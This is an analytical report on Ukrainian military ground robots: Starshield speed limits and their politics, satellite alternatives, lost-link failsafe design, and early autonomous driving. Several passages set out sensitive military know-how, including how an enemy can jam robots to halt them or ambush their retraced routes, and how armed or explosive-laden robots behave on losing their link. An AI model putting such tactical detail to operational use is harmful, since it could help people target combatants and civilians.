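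Musk and the Trump administration gave conflicting accounts of who controls Starshield. Musk wrote on X on 15 October that Starshield systems "are owned and controlled by the US government" and that the US military, and ultimately the president, decide any limits on them. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said the Pentagon had issued no directives, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the government did not control how a private company's product was used. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network* and the Wall Street Journal both reported that the decision to restrict Ukraine's access was Musk's. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's Starshield access is still crippled* (2026), the Telegraph's sources said Musk had suggested the restriction to Trump, who agreed.

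These accounts conflict less than they seem to. SpaceX staff run the network, and a source who works on Starlink's use in Ukraine told Oboronka that the Pentagon could not have made the change without them. SpaceX was therefore almost certainly involved, and the accounts differ over whether the idea began there or in the White House.

SpaceX has said that nothing changed and has blamed a technical issue. Kirill Lyukov of the Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity that supplies drones to the army, did not rule out a software glitch. That explanation is hard to believe because the limit was a round number of miles an hour and Starshield kept working normally outside Ukraine's borders, whereas the July 2025 fault affected everyone.

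The limit came amid a quarrel over Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil refineries, which Washington wanted stopped. Starshield doesn't work over Russia, so the limit could not have prevented those attacks. If the two were connected at all, the limit was a way to put pressure on Ukraine.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump told Musk on 21 October to lift the limits. Ukrainian officials were still seeing the limits two days later. CBS News' *Ukraine says it regained full use of Starlink* reported that the defence minister, Yevhenii Khmara, announced on 24 October that connections were stable above 250 miles an hour (about 400 kilometres an hour).

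Drone units have reported the 161-kilometre limit again since 10 November, according to Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal article. By 27 November it applied only over Russian-occupied territory, two military sources said in The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*. It was still in force in early December. Musk had accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms of service by using the civilian system for lethal attacks, and said he had closed this "loophole" (Cook, 2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*).

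### Were any ground robots affected?

A robot moving at 10 kilometres an hour is travelling at a sixth of the lowest reported speed threshold. Even the Ark-1 attack robot, with a top speed of about 40 kilometres an hour, stays well below it. In theory, the October limits should not have affected ground robots.

There are some signs that the restrictions affected ground robots. Units told Oboronka that ordinary Starlink terminals had also malfunctioned, disrupting some supply missions by bomber drones and ground robots. One pilot described losing the link to a slow supply drone a few minutes after take-off. The ministry listed front-line logistics among the affected work, without saying whether it meant robots. Two soldiers in the Donbas who pilot ground robots and FPV drones confirmed the restrictions to Politico. Antena 3's *Ucrainenii spun că oprirea sau restricționarea Starlink echivalează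 cu „un atac nuclear”* summarises the Politico article but does not say that their robots stopped.

Other evidence suggests that the effect was small. Serhii Sternenko, a prominent Ukrainian volunteer who raises money for drones, said that ordinary terminals worked as before (Главком's *Чи зможе Україна воювати без Starlink*). Ground units with stationary terminals barely noticed the change, according to TechRadar. Ukraine's monthly count of robot missions rose in October even though the limits were in force for ten days of the month. The count includes both satellite and radio missions, so a modest loss might not show in it, but a large one probably would.

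It is not clear why a slow terminal would have failed. The change may have had side effects on ordinary accounts, or the crews may have blamed it for dropouts that happen every week. False GPS signals could also be the cause. If the network calculates a terminal's speed from its GPS position, a spoofer that shifts the apparent position by a kilometre in ten seconds would make a crawling robot appear to move at 360 kilometres an hour. Nobody has reported this, but robots near the front receive false signals often enough for it to be worth checking.

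Robots also depend on drones that the limits may have affected. A relay drone carrying a Starlink terminal can pass signals to other machines, and strike drones keep Russian drone crews and their supplies away from the robots' routes. A long interruption to the drones could make those routes more dangerous even if every robot's own link still worked.

### Russian, European and other alternatives

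Russia has the stronger incentive to replace Starlink because it has already lost access. It plans a low-orbit network called Rassvet. Brovdi warned in May 2026 that Russia could have its own communications network across much of the front within a year, but said the existing prototypes were primitive, large and easy to detect. TechRadar has since reported that Rassvet is losing satellites faster than Russia can build them.

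For now, Russia is falling back on older satellites. Beskrestnov says its troops are receiving terminals that work through the Yamal and Express systems (Khomenko, in *Russia Turns to Homegrown Satellite Systems After Starlink Access Cut*), and one of the newer terminals, the Sprint-030, is much smaller than its predecessors. Yamal and Express satellites are geostationary, and their high orbit causes a half-second delay. That is bad for a fast drone, but ground robots are slow enough to tolerate it. The terminal must still keep pointing at the satellite while the robot bounces over rough ground.

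Ukraine's most obvious substitute for Starlink is OneWeb, the low-orbit network of the French company Eutelsat. It is already working, but it has far fewer satellites and more expensive terminals. It also depends partly on SpaceX. In November Eutelsat was preparing to launch 32 replacement satellites on a SpaceX rocket, according to SatNews' *Ukraine Reports Renewed Starshield Velocity Restrictions on Military Drones* (2026). The European Union's own network, IRIS², is not due until 2029, and Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, has conceded that Europe can't replace Starlink in the short term.

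Amazon's low-orbit network, Leo, had fewer than 400 satellites in October, compared with about 11,150 for Starlink. Even at full size, it would belong to another American company, and a White House that wanted to slow Ukraine's service could pressure Amazon too.

Ukrainian forces used HiSKY, an Israeli satellite service, in a November attack on the bridge between Russia and Crimea. Unlike Starlink, it works inside Russia. But it needs specialists on hand during each mission, which may be acceptable for a strike on a bridge but is harder to provide for the roughly one thousand missions that robots now complete each day.

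On the ground, mobile networks cover only some areas and are easier to jam, and mesh networks need expensive equipment and often delay the video. Switching is also slow because manufacturers have set up many Ukrainian drones for SpaceX's service, and units often have to send them back to the factory to have another link fitted. A modular robot such as the TerMIT should be easier to convert.

The remaining option is to carry several links at once, as Latvia's Natrix does with Starlink and two radios. Radio is a useful backup because a decision in California or Washington cannot affect it. If the satellite link works 95 percent of the time and the radio 90 percent, and their failures are unrelated, both are down together only half a percent of the time. But a radio with a two-kilometre range covers only about the first seventh of a 15-kilometre supply route, leaving the robot with just the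 satellite link for the rest. A relay drone closes most of that gap, but it needs another crew and gives the enemy another target.

A backup radio can reach much farther if it uses low frequencies and carries only commands and status reports, not video. An operator could still use it to order the robot home, if the robot can find its own way.

### Accepting the dependence or ending it

Ukraine's Third Army Corps used Starlink this autumn in Operation Vivaldi, a counter-offensive in which it sent robots and drones into and behind Russian positions and retook more than a dozen settlements. John Roberts, a senior American military adviser to the corps, argued for staying with Starlink because "there's not an alternative that's as easy to use," according to a newspaper article reposted in Drudge Retort's *Musk Approached Trump to Slow Down Starlink in Ukraine*. Dmytro Batekha, who founded the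 Ukrainian analysis group Oko Hora, also says there is no fully viable replacement.

The record since 2022 partly supports them. No one has shut off Ukraine's service completely, and most of the restrictions have been local or temporary. The provider's control also helped Ukraine in February, when the provider took away a Russian capability that jamming had failed to stop. And an expensive second satellite terminal is not worth fitting to a robot that costs $12,000 and may last only seven or eight trips.

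James, an American communications engineer who runs a fibre-optics laboratory in a battalion of Ukraine's Azov corps, drew the opposite lesson from February. In Euromaidan Press' *Starlink crackdown cripples Russians* he called the crackdown a wake-up call, because "the shoe might be on the other foot soon enough". Eight months later Ukraine was the side affected, and it spent ten days telephoning the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and SpaceX without finding anyone who would admit to giving the order. A commander can plan around bad weather, or a jammer whose position is known, much more easily than around a setting that someone unknown can change overnight.

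The speed limits that returned in November apply only on the occupied side of the front line, which may matter more to robot operators than the speed itself. Ground robots work on both sides of that line. If SpaceX or Washington replaced the speed limit over occupied territory with a complete block, as already exists over Russia, a robot would lose its link on crossing the line, however slowly it moved. Because cells are roughly 20 kilometres across, a block could also affect ground that Ukraine holds. No one has publicly threatened this, but it would require no new technology.

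Under Europe's own timetable, the dependence can't end completely before the end of the decade. Ukraine's current Starshield contract, which Germany pays for, runs only to April 2027, according to a Radio Free Europe journalist whom Militarnyi cites. In the meantime, units should probably choose links based on what the robot carries. Losing a robot full of water and ammunition because of a lost link is tolerable, so Starlink alone will do for most supply trips. A robot carrying a wounded soldier should have a second link that SpaceX does not control, even if that requires a relay drone and makes the mission slower and more complicated.

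## What a robot is programmed to do when its link fails

A second link makes a total loss of contact rarer but can't rule it out, so somebody has to decide before the trip what the robot will do on its own. This is called its lost-link behaviour, and it can start only once the robot detects that the link is lost.

### Detecting the loss

A robot can detect a failed link only by the absence of incoming messages. The control station therefore sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and each arrival restarts a timer on the robot. If the timer reaches a set limit, the software treats the link as lost. In MAVLink, an open message format for drones and small robots, systems on radio links typically send one heartbeat a second and count the other side as disconnected after four or five go missing, according to MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*. ArduPilot, a free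 autopilot that also steers ground vehicles, has a default limit of five seconds, according to *Failsafes*, part of its manual. Military robots may well use other values.

At 10 kilometres an hour, a robot covers 14 metres in five seconds. *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for PX4, another open autopilot used mostly on aircraft, warns that the timeout for loss of manual control must be short, because the vehicle keeps following the last stick position until the timeout expires. A ground robot built the same way would keep turning if it lost its link during a turn, and could leave the road.

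But a short limit causes false alarms. Suppose each heartbeat has a 10 percent chance of going missing, independently of the others. Over a five-hour trip with 18,000 heartbeats, a limit of two missed heartbeats in a row would produce about 160 false alarms, a limit of four would produce one or two, and a limit of five would produce one every six trips. The true numbers would be higher because real losses come in clusters: a tree line that blocks one heartbeat usually blocks the next. A two-second gap looks the same as a permanent loss until it ends. The gaps of 10 to 20 seconds that Ukrainian drone crews reported on Starshield in October would have exceeded a five-second limit every time, although the link came back by itself.

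Designers program robots to respond to a lost link in stages. By default, the PX4 autopilot holds the vehicle in place for a set time before taking more drastic action, and its manual suggests a longer delay for long-range flights. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes a similar rule for aeroplanes. After a short loss the aircraft circles, since turning may help its antenna recover the signal, and after a longer one it flies home. If the signal returns while the aircraft is circling, it resumes its earlier task. Once it has started for home, it keeps going even if the signal returns, until the pilot selects another mode.

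A link can also fail in just one direction. A robot may still receive heartbeats but send no video, so the operator cannot see its surroundings and the robot's timer detects no fault. ArduPilot's aeroplane software can detect this if the radio reports whether the ground station is still receiving the aircraft's signal. Similarly, a control station can crash but keep sending heartbeats from a part of the program that is still running. Developers should prevent this, according to MAVLink's guidance.

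### From switching links to driving on

Switching to another link requires the least autonomy from the robot, because the operator stays in control. The switch is quick only if the spare link is already running, since a satellite terminal or radio that has been off needs time to start up and connect.

If no link is left, the robot can stop. Stopping requires no map, position fix or sensors, so it works even when an enemy is also jamming GPS.

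A robot programmed to hold position and wait keeps its computer and radios on, and does something else if the link has not returned within a set time. The wait gives the crew time to send up a relay drone. When several robots work together, the others can move to restore the connection. *Multi-robot coordination for connectivity recovery after unpredictable environment changes* (2025) studies this problem and cites earlier work in which connected robots form a chain of relays and guide the disconnected ones back.

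A more independent robot drives back to where it last had a signal. ArduPilot's ground-vehicle software can send a vehicle straight home, or use a mode called SmartRTL that retraces the vehicle's own track. The choice of route matters more on land than in the air, because a direct line home may cross a stream or a minefield. *RCAMP* (2017) describes a planner for search-and-rescue robots that instead estimates where the signal is likely to be good and sends the robot there, taking account of obstacles and the robot's original goal, but demonstrates it only in simulation. According to Delo.ua's *НРК зможуть працювати без GPS*, the Ukrainian-Estonian company Farsight Vision hopes that by the end of 2026 robots will return by themselves to the point of link loss, or to a base, over a few kilometres, and later over 30 to 40.

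The most independent option is for the robot to keep going. *Real-Time Remote Control via VR over Limited Wireless Connectivity* (2024) describes a small laboratory robot that, on losing its link, computes the shortest path to the last target it was given and drives there. The operator's map shows a virtual copy moving along the same path at a constant speed, but this estimate of the robot's position will be wrong if the robot has hit something. ArduPilot has a simpler setting that lets a vehicle ignore the loss of its ground station while following a stored route.

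LB.ua reported that a robot operator in Ukraine's 429th "Achilles" unmanned systems brigade, call sign Veselyi, said robots that lose their video may stop in dangerous places and never come back. The brigade has used a Tencore module that detects the loss and keeps the robot driving by preset rules.

### Rules from unmanned aviation

Much of this practice comes from unmanned aircraft, which needed firm rules because an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air. The US Federal Aviation Administration's notice *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operational Approval* (2013) states that the aim of any lost-link procedure is to keep the aircraft predictable. The agency's drone office agreed each procedure with air traffic control in advance and included it in the operator's authorisation to fly. The procedure set the aircraft's route, the points where it would circle to regain the link, and the places where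 it could end the flight if the aircraft could not be recovered. Routes had to keep to water or thinly populated land and avoid unexpected turns. If the link did not return within an agreed time, the aircraft could land by itself, try another circling point, or go to a termination point and circle until its fuel ran out.

In 2016 the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* gave unmanned aircraft that lose their link a transponder code, 7400, which shows on a controller's radar display that nobody is steering. It defined the link as lost if it failed in either direction. FAA researchers also tested what controllers need, and suggested that controllers be informed within two minutes and that the aircraft not turn for at least four minutes after controllers receive its lost-link route (FAA). But for more than a decade the agency wrote these procedures separately for each type of aircraft.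 The standards body RTCA has since published a common procedure, DO-400, so that other pilots can know what an aircraft will do without knowing what it is or who operates it, according to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS*.

The 2013 notice also required that a pilot be able to intervene directly, except when the aircraft had lost its link. In effect, the FAA accepted a period without human control as long as everyone concerned knew beforehand what would happen.

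A predictable path after a lost link is harder to use safely in war. Air traffic controllers use an aircraft's predictable path to keep other aircraft away, but an enemy who learns a ground robot's pattern can wait beside its path with a drone. The robot's crew needs to be able to predict its behaviour without the enemy being able to do the same.

### Kaban

Kaban, a kit from the company Drone Fight Group, lets an ordinary car or armoured vehicle be driven remotely without altering its structure, and a soldier can still get in and drive. TechRadar's *Ukraine's army is turning Humvees into remote-controlled vehicles connected by Starlink* reports that the company has delivered three converted Humvees to Ukrainian units and that the country has more than 5,000 Humvees in total.

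The operator normally drives over Starlink. If that fails, the kit has analogue video and a radio control channel, and if it finds no connection, it stops the vehicle. TechRadar presents the stop as automatic, but LB.ua's *Ukraine Develops Remote-Control System That Turns Cars Into Uncrewed Vehicles* (2026) says only that the system "can" do it, so it may be a setting that the crew chooses. The developer has not published how long the kit waits before stopping the vehicle or how far the backup radio reaches. Unless that radio reaches much farther than most ground radios, a vehicle that loses Starlink will stop on most of a supply route.

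Stopping when the link fails suits the rest of Kaban's design. When an enemy feeds the vehicle false GPS signals, the operator can correct its position on the map by hand, but only while the link works. If the Humvee tried to drive itself home without the link while receiving false GPS signals, it would follow a wrong position and no operator would notice the error.

It is less clear that stopping suits the battlefield. Beskrestnov warned that a robot without its control channel either stops or goes out of control, and is exposed either way. According to Euromaidan Press, even a brief loss can take a robot out of the fight, whatever its mechanical condition. Kaban's automatic stop addresses the loss of control, which is useful in a vehicle of several tonnes. But the stopped vehicle is still exposed, and a stationary Humvee is a far larger target than a TerMIT. Beskrestnov's remedies were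 relays, a mix of different links, and modes in which the robot drives itself. As described, Kaban offers only the mix of links.

### Stopping or driving on: an illustration

This example uses assumed numbers to illustrate the choice between stopping and driving on. A supply robot loses its link in the open. The signal returns 100 metres further along its route, which the robot would cover in 36 seconds at 10 kilometres an hour. If it stops, the link comes back after five minutes, and the operator then drives it the same 100 metres. Drones destroy 30 percent of robots in the open each hour, moving or not. If the robot drives the 100 metres without the link, it has a 1 percent chance of getting stuck or hitting a mine. That risk is negligible when the operator is driving.

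The robot that stops is exposed for 5 minutes 36 seconds, or 0.093 hours. Its chance of being lost is 1 − 0.7^0.093, about 3.3 percent. The robot that drives on is exposed for 0.01 hours, which costs 0.4 percent, and the risk of driving blind brings its total to about 1.4 percent. Driving on is clearly better here, but changing any one of several assumptions reverses the result:

| Assumption changed | Loss if it stops and waits | Loss if it drives on |
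|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Link returns after 30 seconds, not five minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Blind driving carries a 5% risk, not 1% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| Stopping place has cover, so drones destroy 3% an hour there | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| No signal after 100 metres, so the robot waits five minutes there instead | 3.3% | 4.2% |

Both robots must eventually cover the 100 metres, so the comparison is between the danger of waiting and the danger of driving without the link. Waiting five minutes carries a 2.9 percent risk, so driving on is safer only if the software can cover those 100 metres at a lower risk than that. This seems plausible on a road the robot has driven many times, but it may not be in mud and fresh craters.

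When the link drops, the length of the outage is unknown. Waiting 30 seconds before driving on raises the risk from 1.4 to only 1.6 percent, and it avoids blind driving if the link returns within that time. For a robot in the open that can follow a stored route, waiting and then driving on is probably the best simple rule.

### What the robot is carrying

The example counts every loss as equal, which is roughly right for a cargo robot. If it fails, the unit loses supplies and a machine. Ground robots cost from about $1,000 to $64,000, according to Associated Press figures in UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*, and one platoon commander said the expense is significant when three or four are destroyed in a week. Going back only delays the delivery, so a cargo robot should take whichever option is most likely to save it.

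A long wait for the link to return can also kill a wounded soldier on board. But if the robot drives on alone and tips into a crater, it could injure someone who can't climb out, so it needs better software before it does that. Going back to the last point with a signal can be the worst choice, because on the way out of the combat zone that point may lie towards the enemy. Once the casualty is loaded, the rule has to change from returning to the last signal to continuing towards the rear. The same commander said that the wounded do not always agree to travel by robot. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* puts robots' share of all medical evacuations at no more than 0.3 percent.

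A robot carrying explosives should not return by itself, because it would bring a live charge back to its own crew. It should not continue to its destination either, because nobody could check what was there when it arrived. Stopping with the fuse made safe is the least bad option, although it leaves a bomb on a road that friendly troops or civilians may use. The FAA's 2013 notice required anyone using an unmanned aircraft to carry or drop loads to submit a specific procedure for losing the link with the load on board, and the same requirement would make sense for ground robots.

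A robot with a gun needs separate rules for driving and firing. Stopping does little harm if the robot is guarding a position, since it is already where its unit wants it. If it loses contact while moving, a retreat can save the weapon, but it also sends an uncontrolled armed robot towards its own side's trenches. The crew would need to warn the troops there, and should disable the gun before the robot moves.

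### What can go wrong

A robot that stops intact near the enemy is easy to capture. The enemy gains the cargo, the machine and possibly a working Starlink terminal, which stays on Ukraine's list of approved terminals until somebody reports it lost. The robot's memory may also hold its route and its home point, which would show where the crew launches from. A converted Humvee can still be driven by hand, so whichever side reaches it first can drive it away. Software could erase the stored route once the wait for the link to return has run out, but an explosive charge that destroys the robot after link loss is much riskier, because the robot may detect a loss that hasn't happened.

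A robot can lose its link for ordinary reasons. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* lists an operator switching off the control station, a radio losing power and a disconnected wire, and the vehicle cannot tell any of these from jamming. ArduPilot's aeroplane manual warns that an aircraft on the ground can start its motor if it loses contact with the station. A ground robot set to return home could likewise drive off while soldiers were loading it, so the crew should enable that setting only after stepping away.

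The opposite fault is failing to detect a lost link. When the signal disappears, some receivers can send preset values that the autopilot cannot distinguish from real commands. Very old receivers repeat the last steering command with the throttle at its minimum. ArduPilot's check for a lost ground station stays inactive if no station ever connected. Crews can find these faults before a mission by raising the robot's wheels or tracks off the ground, switching off the transmitter and watching what the robot does.

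An enemy can also trigger lost-link behaviour on purpose. A jammer placed beside an open stretch of road will halt every robot that is set to stop when it loses its link. If the robots retrace their tracks instead, the enemy knows their route and can lay a mine behind them or land an FPV drone beside the track to wait for them. A robot that goes all the way home may lead a reconnaissance drone to its crew. Choosing a new way back avoids the ambush but takes the robot over ground that nobody has checked for mines. Crews can reduce the risk by ending the return at a covered spot well short of their own position, and by changing that spot between trips.

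## Driving without an operator, from trials to the combat missions of 2026

A robot that loses its link can keep driving only if its software can drive it, and in early 2026 few robots in Ukraine had such software. According to RAND's April commentary *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), people still steered most ground robots remotely. The robots' autonomous functions mostly served narrow tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions.

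News reports sometimes blur the difference. When Zelenskyy announced that month that robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry, The Decoder warned that "unmanned" did not mean "autonomous". It cited the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as noting that operators had steered the robots by hand in a similar attack near Lyptsi in December 2024. By early December 2026, two Ukrainian units had reported combat missions in which software did at least part of the driving.

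### How a robot drives itself off road

Autonomous driving is very hard even for a taxi with road markings and traffic rules to go by. A robot on a supply route near the front faces mud, craters and wrecks, and jamming often blocks GPS. Its navigation software estimates the robot's position, identifies which ground it can cross, plans a path and corrects that path as the robot moves, repeating the cycle several times a second.

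Tracking a robot's position without GPS is difficult because most substitutes drift. Tracks slip in mud, so a robot that measures distance by counting their turns may record 5 kilometres when it has travelled 4.75. Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, need no outside signal. Two startups are fitting them to small wheeled robots, according to *Can inertial navigation make ground-robot swarms real?* (Tucker, 2026). But a constant error in measured acceleration causes a position error that grows with the square of the time. An error of a thousandth of the Earth's gravity, left uncorrected, puts the robot 18 metres out after one minute and 1.8 kilometres out after ten. Designers therefore combine inertial sensors with others, and reset the error whenever the robot stops.

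Militarnyi's *Combat Vision Integrates Situational Awareness System into Ratel and Tencore UGVs* describes a system that shows nearby troops where a robot is. The system works fully only if the robot has a jam-resistant antenna or satellite navigation is undisturbed. The added compass gives the robot's direction but not its location, so it cannot replace satellite navigation.

Cameras can measure movement by following fixed points, such as a stone or a fence post, from one frame to the next. These measurements drift too, though more slowly. The robot can remove the accumulated error only by recognising a known place. It can follow a visible road without knowing exactly where it is, but it still needs to know its position at a junction. If its estimate is 50 metres out and two tracks leave the road 30 metres apart, it may take the wrong one.

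Judging the ground is harder still, because shape alone can mislead. Tall grass that the robot could drive through looks like a wall to a laser sensor, and a flooded crater looks flat. The software has to learn from examples which surfaces will hold the robot. Holes are hard to judge from a low vehicle. A camera 80 centimetres up and 10 metres away can see only the top 4 centimetres of the far wall of a half-metre-wide hole, so a deep hole looks the same as a shallow rut. At 3 metres, 13 centimetres of the wall are visible.

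Mistakes can lead to the loss of a robot even when a person is driving. A Ukrainian commander told Ukrainska Pravda in 2025 about a robot that got stuck in mud. The unit sent a second robot with a winch to free it. The Russians destroyed the second robot, and the first then got out.

After assessing the ground, the software typically divides its map into small squares and gives each one a penalty. If the penalty is five points a metre for mud and one for a firm path, crossing 30 metres of mud adds up to 150 points and a 60-metre detour along the path adds up to 60, so the robot takes the detour. The software updates the penalties from new images and plans again. It should also detect that the robot is stuck when the robot's tracks are turning but the view is not changing.

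Onboard software can react to an obstacle sooner than a remote operator because it doesn't have to wait for video to arrive over a link. At 10 kilometres an hour, a robot travels 5.6 metres during a two-second video delay, before its operator has seen the obstacle. If an onboard computer takes a fifth of a second to process a frame, the robot travels 56 centimetres in that time. But that computer has to be powerful. RAND points out that the robot must either carry the processing power, which makes it more expensive and complex, or get the results from elsewhere, which makes it dependent on the link again.

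### RACER and what followed

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had been working on this problem for years. In its Subterranean Challenge, which ran from 2018 to 2021, robots travelled through tunnels, caves and underground city spaces. Its next programme, RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), used faster vehicles in open country. Teams from Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Washington and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory wrote competing software for the same type of off-road buggy.

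DARPA reported that in late 2023 the buggies drove more than 150 miles (about 240 kilometres) over unfamiliar ground in Texas with nobody aboard, at up to 30 miles an hour, about three times the top speed of a TerMIT. The programme then put the software on a 12-ton tracked vehicle. The buggies' total distance is not a measure of how often a person had to step in, and they were not driving under shellfire.

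The programme's main legacy so far is commercial. Ali Agha, who led the NASA team's work on RACER, continued it at a startup, Field AI. IEEE Spectrum's *How Field AI is Conquering Unstructured Autonomy*, from 2024, reports that the company's software lets robots work without earlier maps, GPS or human help. Byron Boots, who led the University of Washington's team, went on to run Overland AI, whose software drove a Marine Corps weapons carrier for several hours. Defence Blog's *U.S. Marine Corps just tested a self-driving artillery platform* considers the duration significant because driving for hours over mixed ground is much harder than a short demonstration. But duration is a weak measure without distance and speed, since a vehicle can spend hours covering very little ground.

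In 2025 American soldiers used two of Overland's own vehicles in 15 practice missions at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri, according to the company's account in Santora's *AI on the battlefield* (2025). The soldiers planned the routes themselves and gave vehicles new tasks partway through. DARPA has also moved on from single vehicles, and in October 2026 it tested four ground robots that searched for a simulated enemy as a team at Fort Knox, Kentucky, with a human approving any use of weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*.

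Ukraine can't simply buy this technology in bulk. The co-founder of a Ukrainian competitor says that foreign autonomy systems cost $100,000 to $200,000, eight to seventeen times the starting price of a TerMIT. Those prices may be a sales pitch, but a unit that expects to lose a robot after seven or eight trips would struggle to justify even a fraction of them. Ukrainian developers have looked for cheaper methods, which also require less of the software.

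### Lanka Robotics and the 100-metre gap

Lanka Robotics, the company behind that price comparison, registered in the summer of 2025 after about three years of work on ground robots. Its module drives the robot for a short distance when the connection fails. TechUkraine's *Lanka Robotics* quotes the co-founder, Sofia, as saying that a robot can drive 100 metres without a connection or GPS, for example where Starlink drops out in a tree line or between tall buildings. The software uses camera images of the ground to choose the robot's course. It can also take the robot back to the last point with a stable connection.

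The module can drive 100 metres without an operator, which takes 36 seconds at 10 kilometres an hour. That is long enough to cover many of the gaps in the link that trees and buildings cause, and Sofia says that even a delay of one or two seconds can lead to the loss of a robot. But 100 metres is far too short for a jammed area, because one Guarantor, the Russian Starlink jammer, covers a circle about 5 kilometres across.

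The software also could not yet recognise or avoid obstacles, so a fallen tree within the 100 metres might have stopped the robot. The company listed this ability as a future feature, along with retracing successful routes and detecting mines. It had tested the module on a training ground with its own cargo robot, the Mamut, and was handing it to military units for trials. It had no combat results to report and was seeking $1 million from investors at the time.

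Even so, this may be the most useful kind of autonomy for the money. The operator drives nearly all the way, and the software has to work for only half a minute at a time. When it succeeds, the operator regains control.

### The Lava regiment's scanned route

On 28 October 2026 the Lava regiment, an unmanned systems unit in the Ukrainian National Guard's Khartiia ("Charter") corps, announced a supply mission with a much longer autonomous run. According to the regiment's figures in Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator*, the robot covered 93 percent of the 20-kilometre route without operator control, and the operator drove the remaining 1.4 kilometres. The company Apex AI is developing the software, and the regiment helped to set the requirements and test it in the field. The mission took place in the Kharkiv sector, according to the news agency Interfax-Ukraine.

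In this method, another robot first drives the route and scans the surroundings with lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing the echoes of laser pulses. Many thousands of these measurements make up a three-dimensional model of the route. The supply robot then follows the model, while its cameras detect the road, its edges and any obstacles, and the software steers. The operator can adjust the track and set the speed for particular stretches.

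Scanning first means the supply robot does not have to find a route, because a person has already chosen one that a similar vehicle could drive. The robot can also correct its drift without GPS by recognising places in the model, although the regiment has not explained how the robot fixes its position. Scanning first probably also saves money, because the expensive laser sensor can sit on one robot that makes few trips while cheaper camera-equipped robots make the rest.

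The scanning robot can also be lost on the route. If every trip carries a 13 percent risk of loss and one scan serves ten supply trips, scanning raises the unit's losses by a tenth. If shelling forces a new scan before each delivery, scanning doubles them.

Later reports made the mission sound more independent than it was. The Ukrainian outlet RBC-Ukraine wrote that the robot covered almost 20 kilometres without an operator's participation, and UNIAN wrote "without human intervention". Both conflict with the regiment's statement that the operator drove 1.4 kilometres. The remaining 93 percent of the route is 18.6 kilometres, which someone may have rounded to "almost 20" and then mistaken for the whole trip.

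### Tencore's AI Kit

The AI Kit, which TerMIT maker Tencore presented publicly in July 2026, is meant to depend on the link least. Unlike the Lava regiment's robot, it needs no advance scan of the route. Off paved roads, it looks for existing tracks, including the wheel marks of earlier vehicles, and estimates whether the robot can get through. If an obstacle such as a fallen tree or a wrecked vehicle blocks the way, the software assesses its size and character without having to identify it, then decides whether the robot can continue or must go another way. It uses a thermal camera at night and in bad weather, according to WinFuture's *Ukraine* (2026).

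Preferring tracks is sensible because a track shows that another vehicle got through, but tracks are also where an enemy would expect the robot and where mines are most likely.

Tencore says that the 429th Achilles brigade used TerMITs with the AI Kit in combat in late August 2026, on a 17-hour route. The company published this only on 2 December, citing security. It gave no distance, and when asked about the length of the route, it again answered 17 hours, according to UNIAN. The Ukrainian outlet Novynarnia reports that 17 hours was the planned duration, so it is unclear how long the trip took.

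A TerMIT has a range of up to 40 kilometres and a top speed of 15 kilometres an hour, according to LB.ua's *TENCORE представила екосистему НРК* (2026). At full speed it would use up that range in less than three hours. If the robot covered 40 kilometres in 17 hours without recharging, it averaged 2.4 kilometres an hour, so it must have moved slowly, waited for long periods, or both. Long waits would be normal, since Veselyi, the Achilles operator, said that such missions can last up to a day and a half.

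It is also unclear whether the software drove in daylight. Tencore announced support for daytime cameras on 28 October, two months after the mission. Until then, development had concentrated on night missions, according to LB.ua's *Tencore додала підтримку денних RGB-камер до модуля AI KIT* (2026). Late August nights in eastern Ukraine last about ten and a half hours, so a 17-hour mission includes at least six hours of daylight. The thermal camera may have worked well enough by day, the operator may have driven, or the robot may have hidden until dark. Unless the share of the route that the software drove is known, the 17-hour figure gives only the length of the mission.

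Sources also disagree about what the kit can do. LB.ua says its main purpose is to continue a mission after the robot has lost both its operator and its navigation coordinates. But WinFuture, which relies on Militarnyi's reporting, says Tencore's engineers are still working on driving without an operator, link or GPS. UNIAN reports that driving without a link is already possible, but that fully autonomous movement without GPS is still in development. UNIAN's account seems the most likely, and it would mean that the kit cannot yet fully do what Tencore sells it to do.

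### Two world firsts

The Lava regiment called its run the first mission of its kind in combat. Tencore called the Achilles mission the world's first military operation with ground platforms under AI control. If both descriptions are right, the Achilles mission has the better claim to be first, because it came two months before the regiment's announcement. Tencore was less sure in an interview published on 11 November, when it called its first combat mission "maybe" the world's first and did not name the unit, according to Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*.

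Neither claim means much without a definition of "autonomous". The bigger problem is that all the information comes from the units and the companies, which want funding, orders and recruits, and they chose which missions to publish. Units had more than 20 AI Kits by the autumn and presumably used them many times, but Tencore has described only one mission in any detail, so the public cannot tell how many others went badly.

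### How widely the AI Kit has spread

Tencore says it has delivered more than 20 kits to combat units and is preparing another 210. LB.ua reports that some will go to units that have already tried the kit and others to units that heard about it from them. By July the company had delivered more than 4,000 ground robots to Ukraine's forces, according to Rozouvan's *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*. The first 20 kits would equip about half a percent of those robots, and all 230 about 6 percent.

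The share should now rise faster. Tencore has announced that every new TerMIT 2.0 will come with the kit, and in June Germany and Ukraine agreed to build thousands of TerMITs together in Germany. Tencore also plans to put the kit in two of its other robots and then offer it to other manufacturers. A version of the kit with much more memory, which could run larger AI models on the robot, is due in spring 2027.

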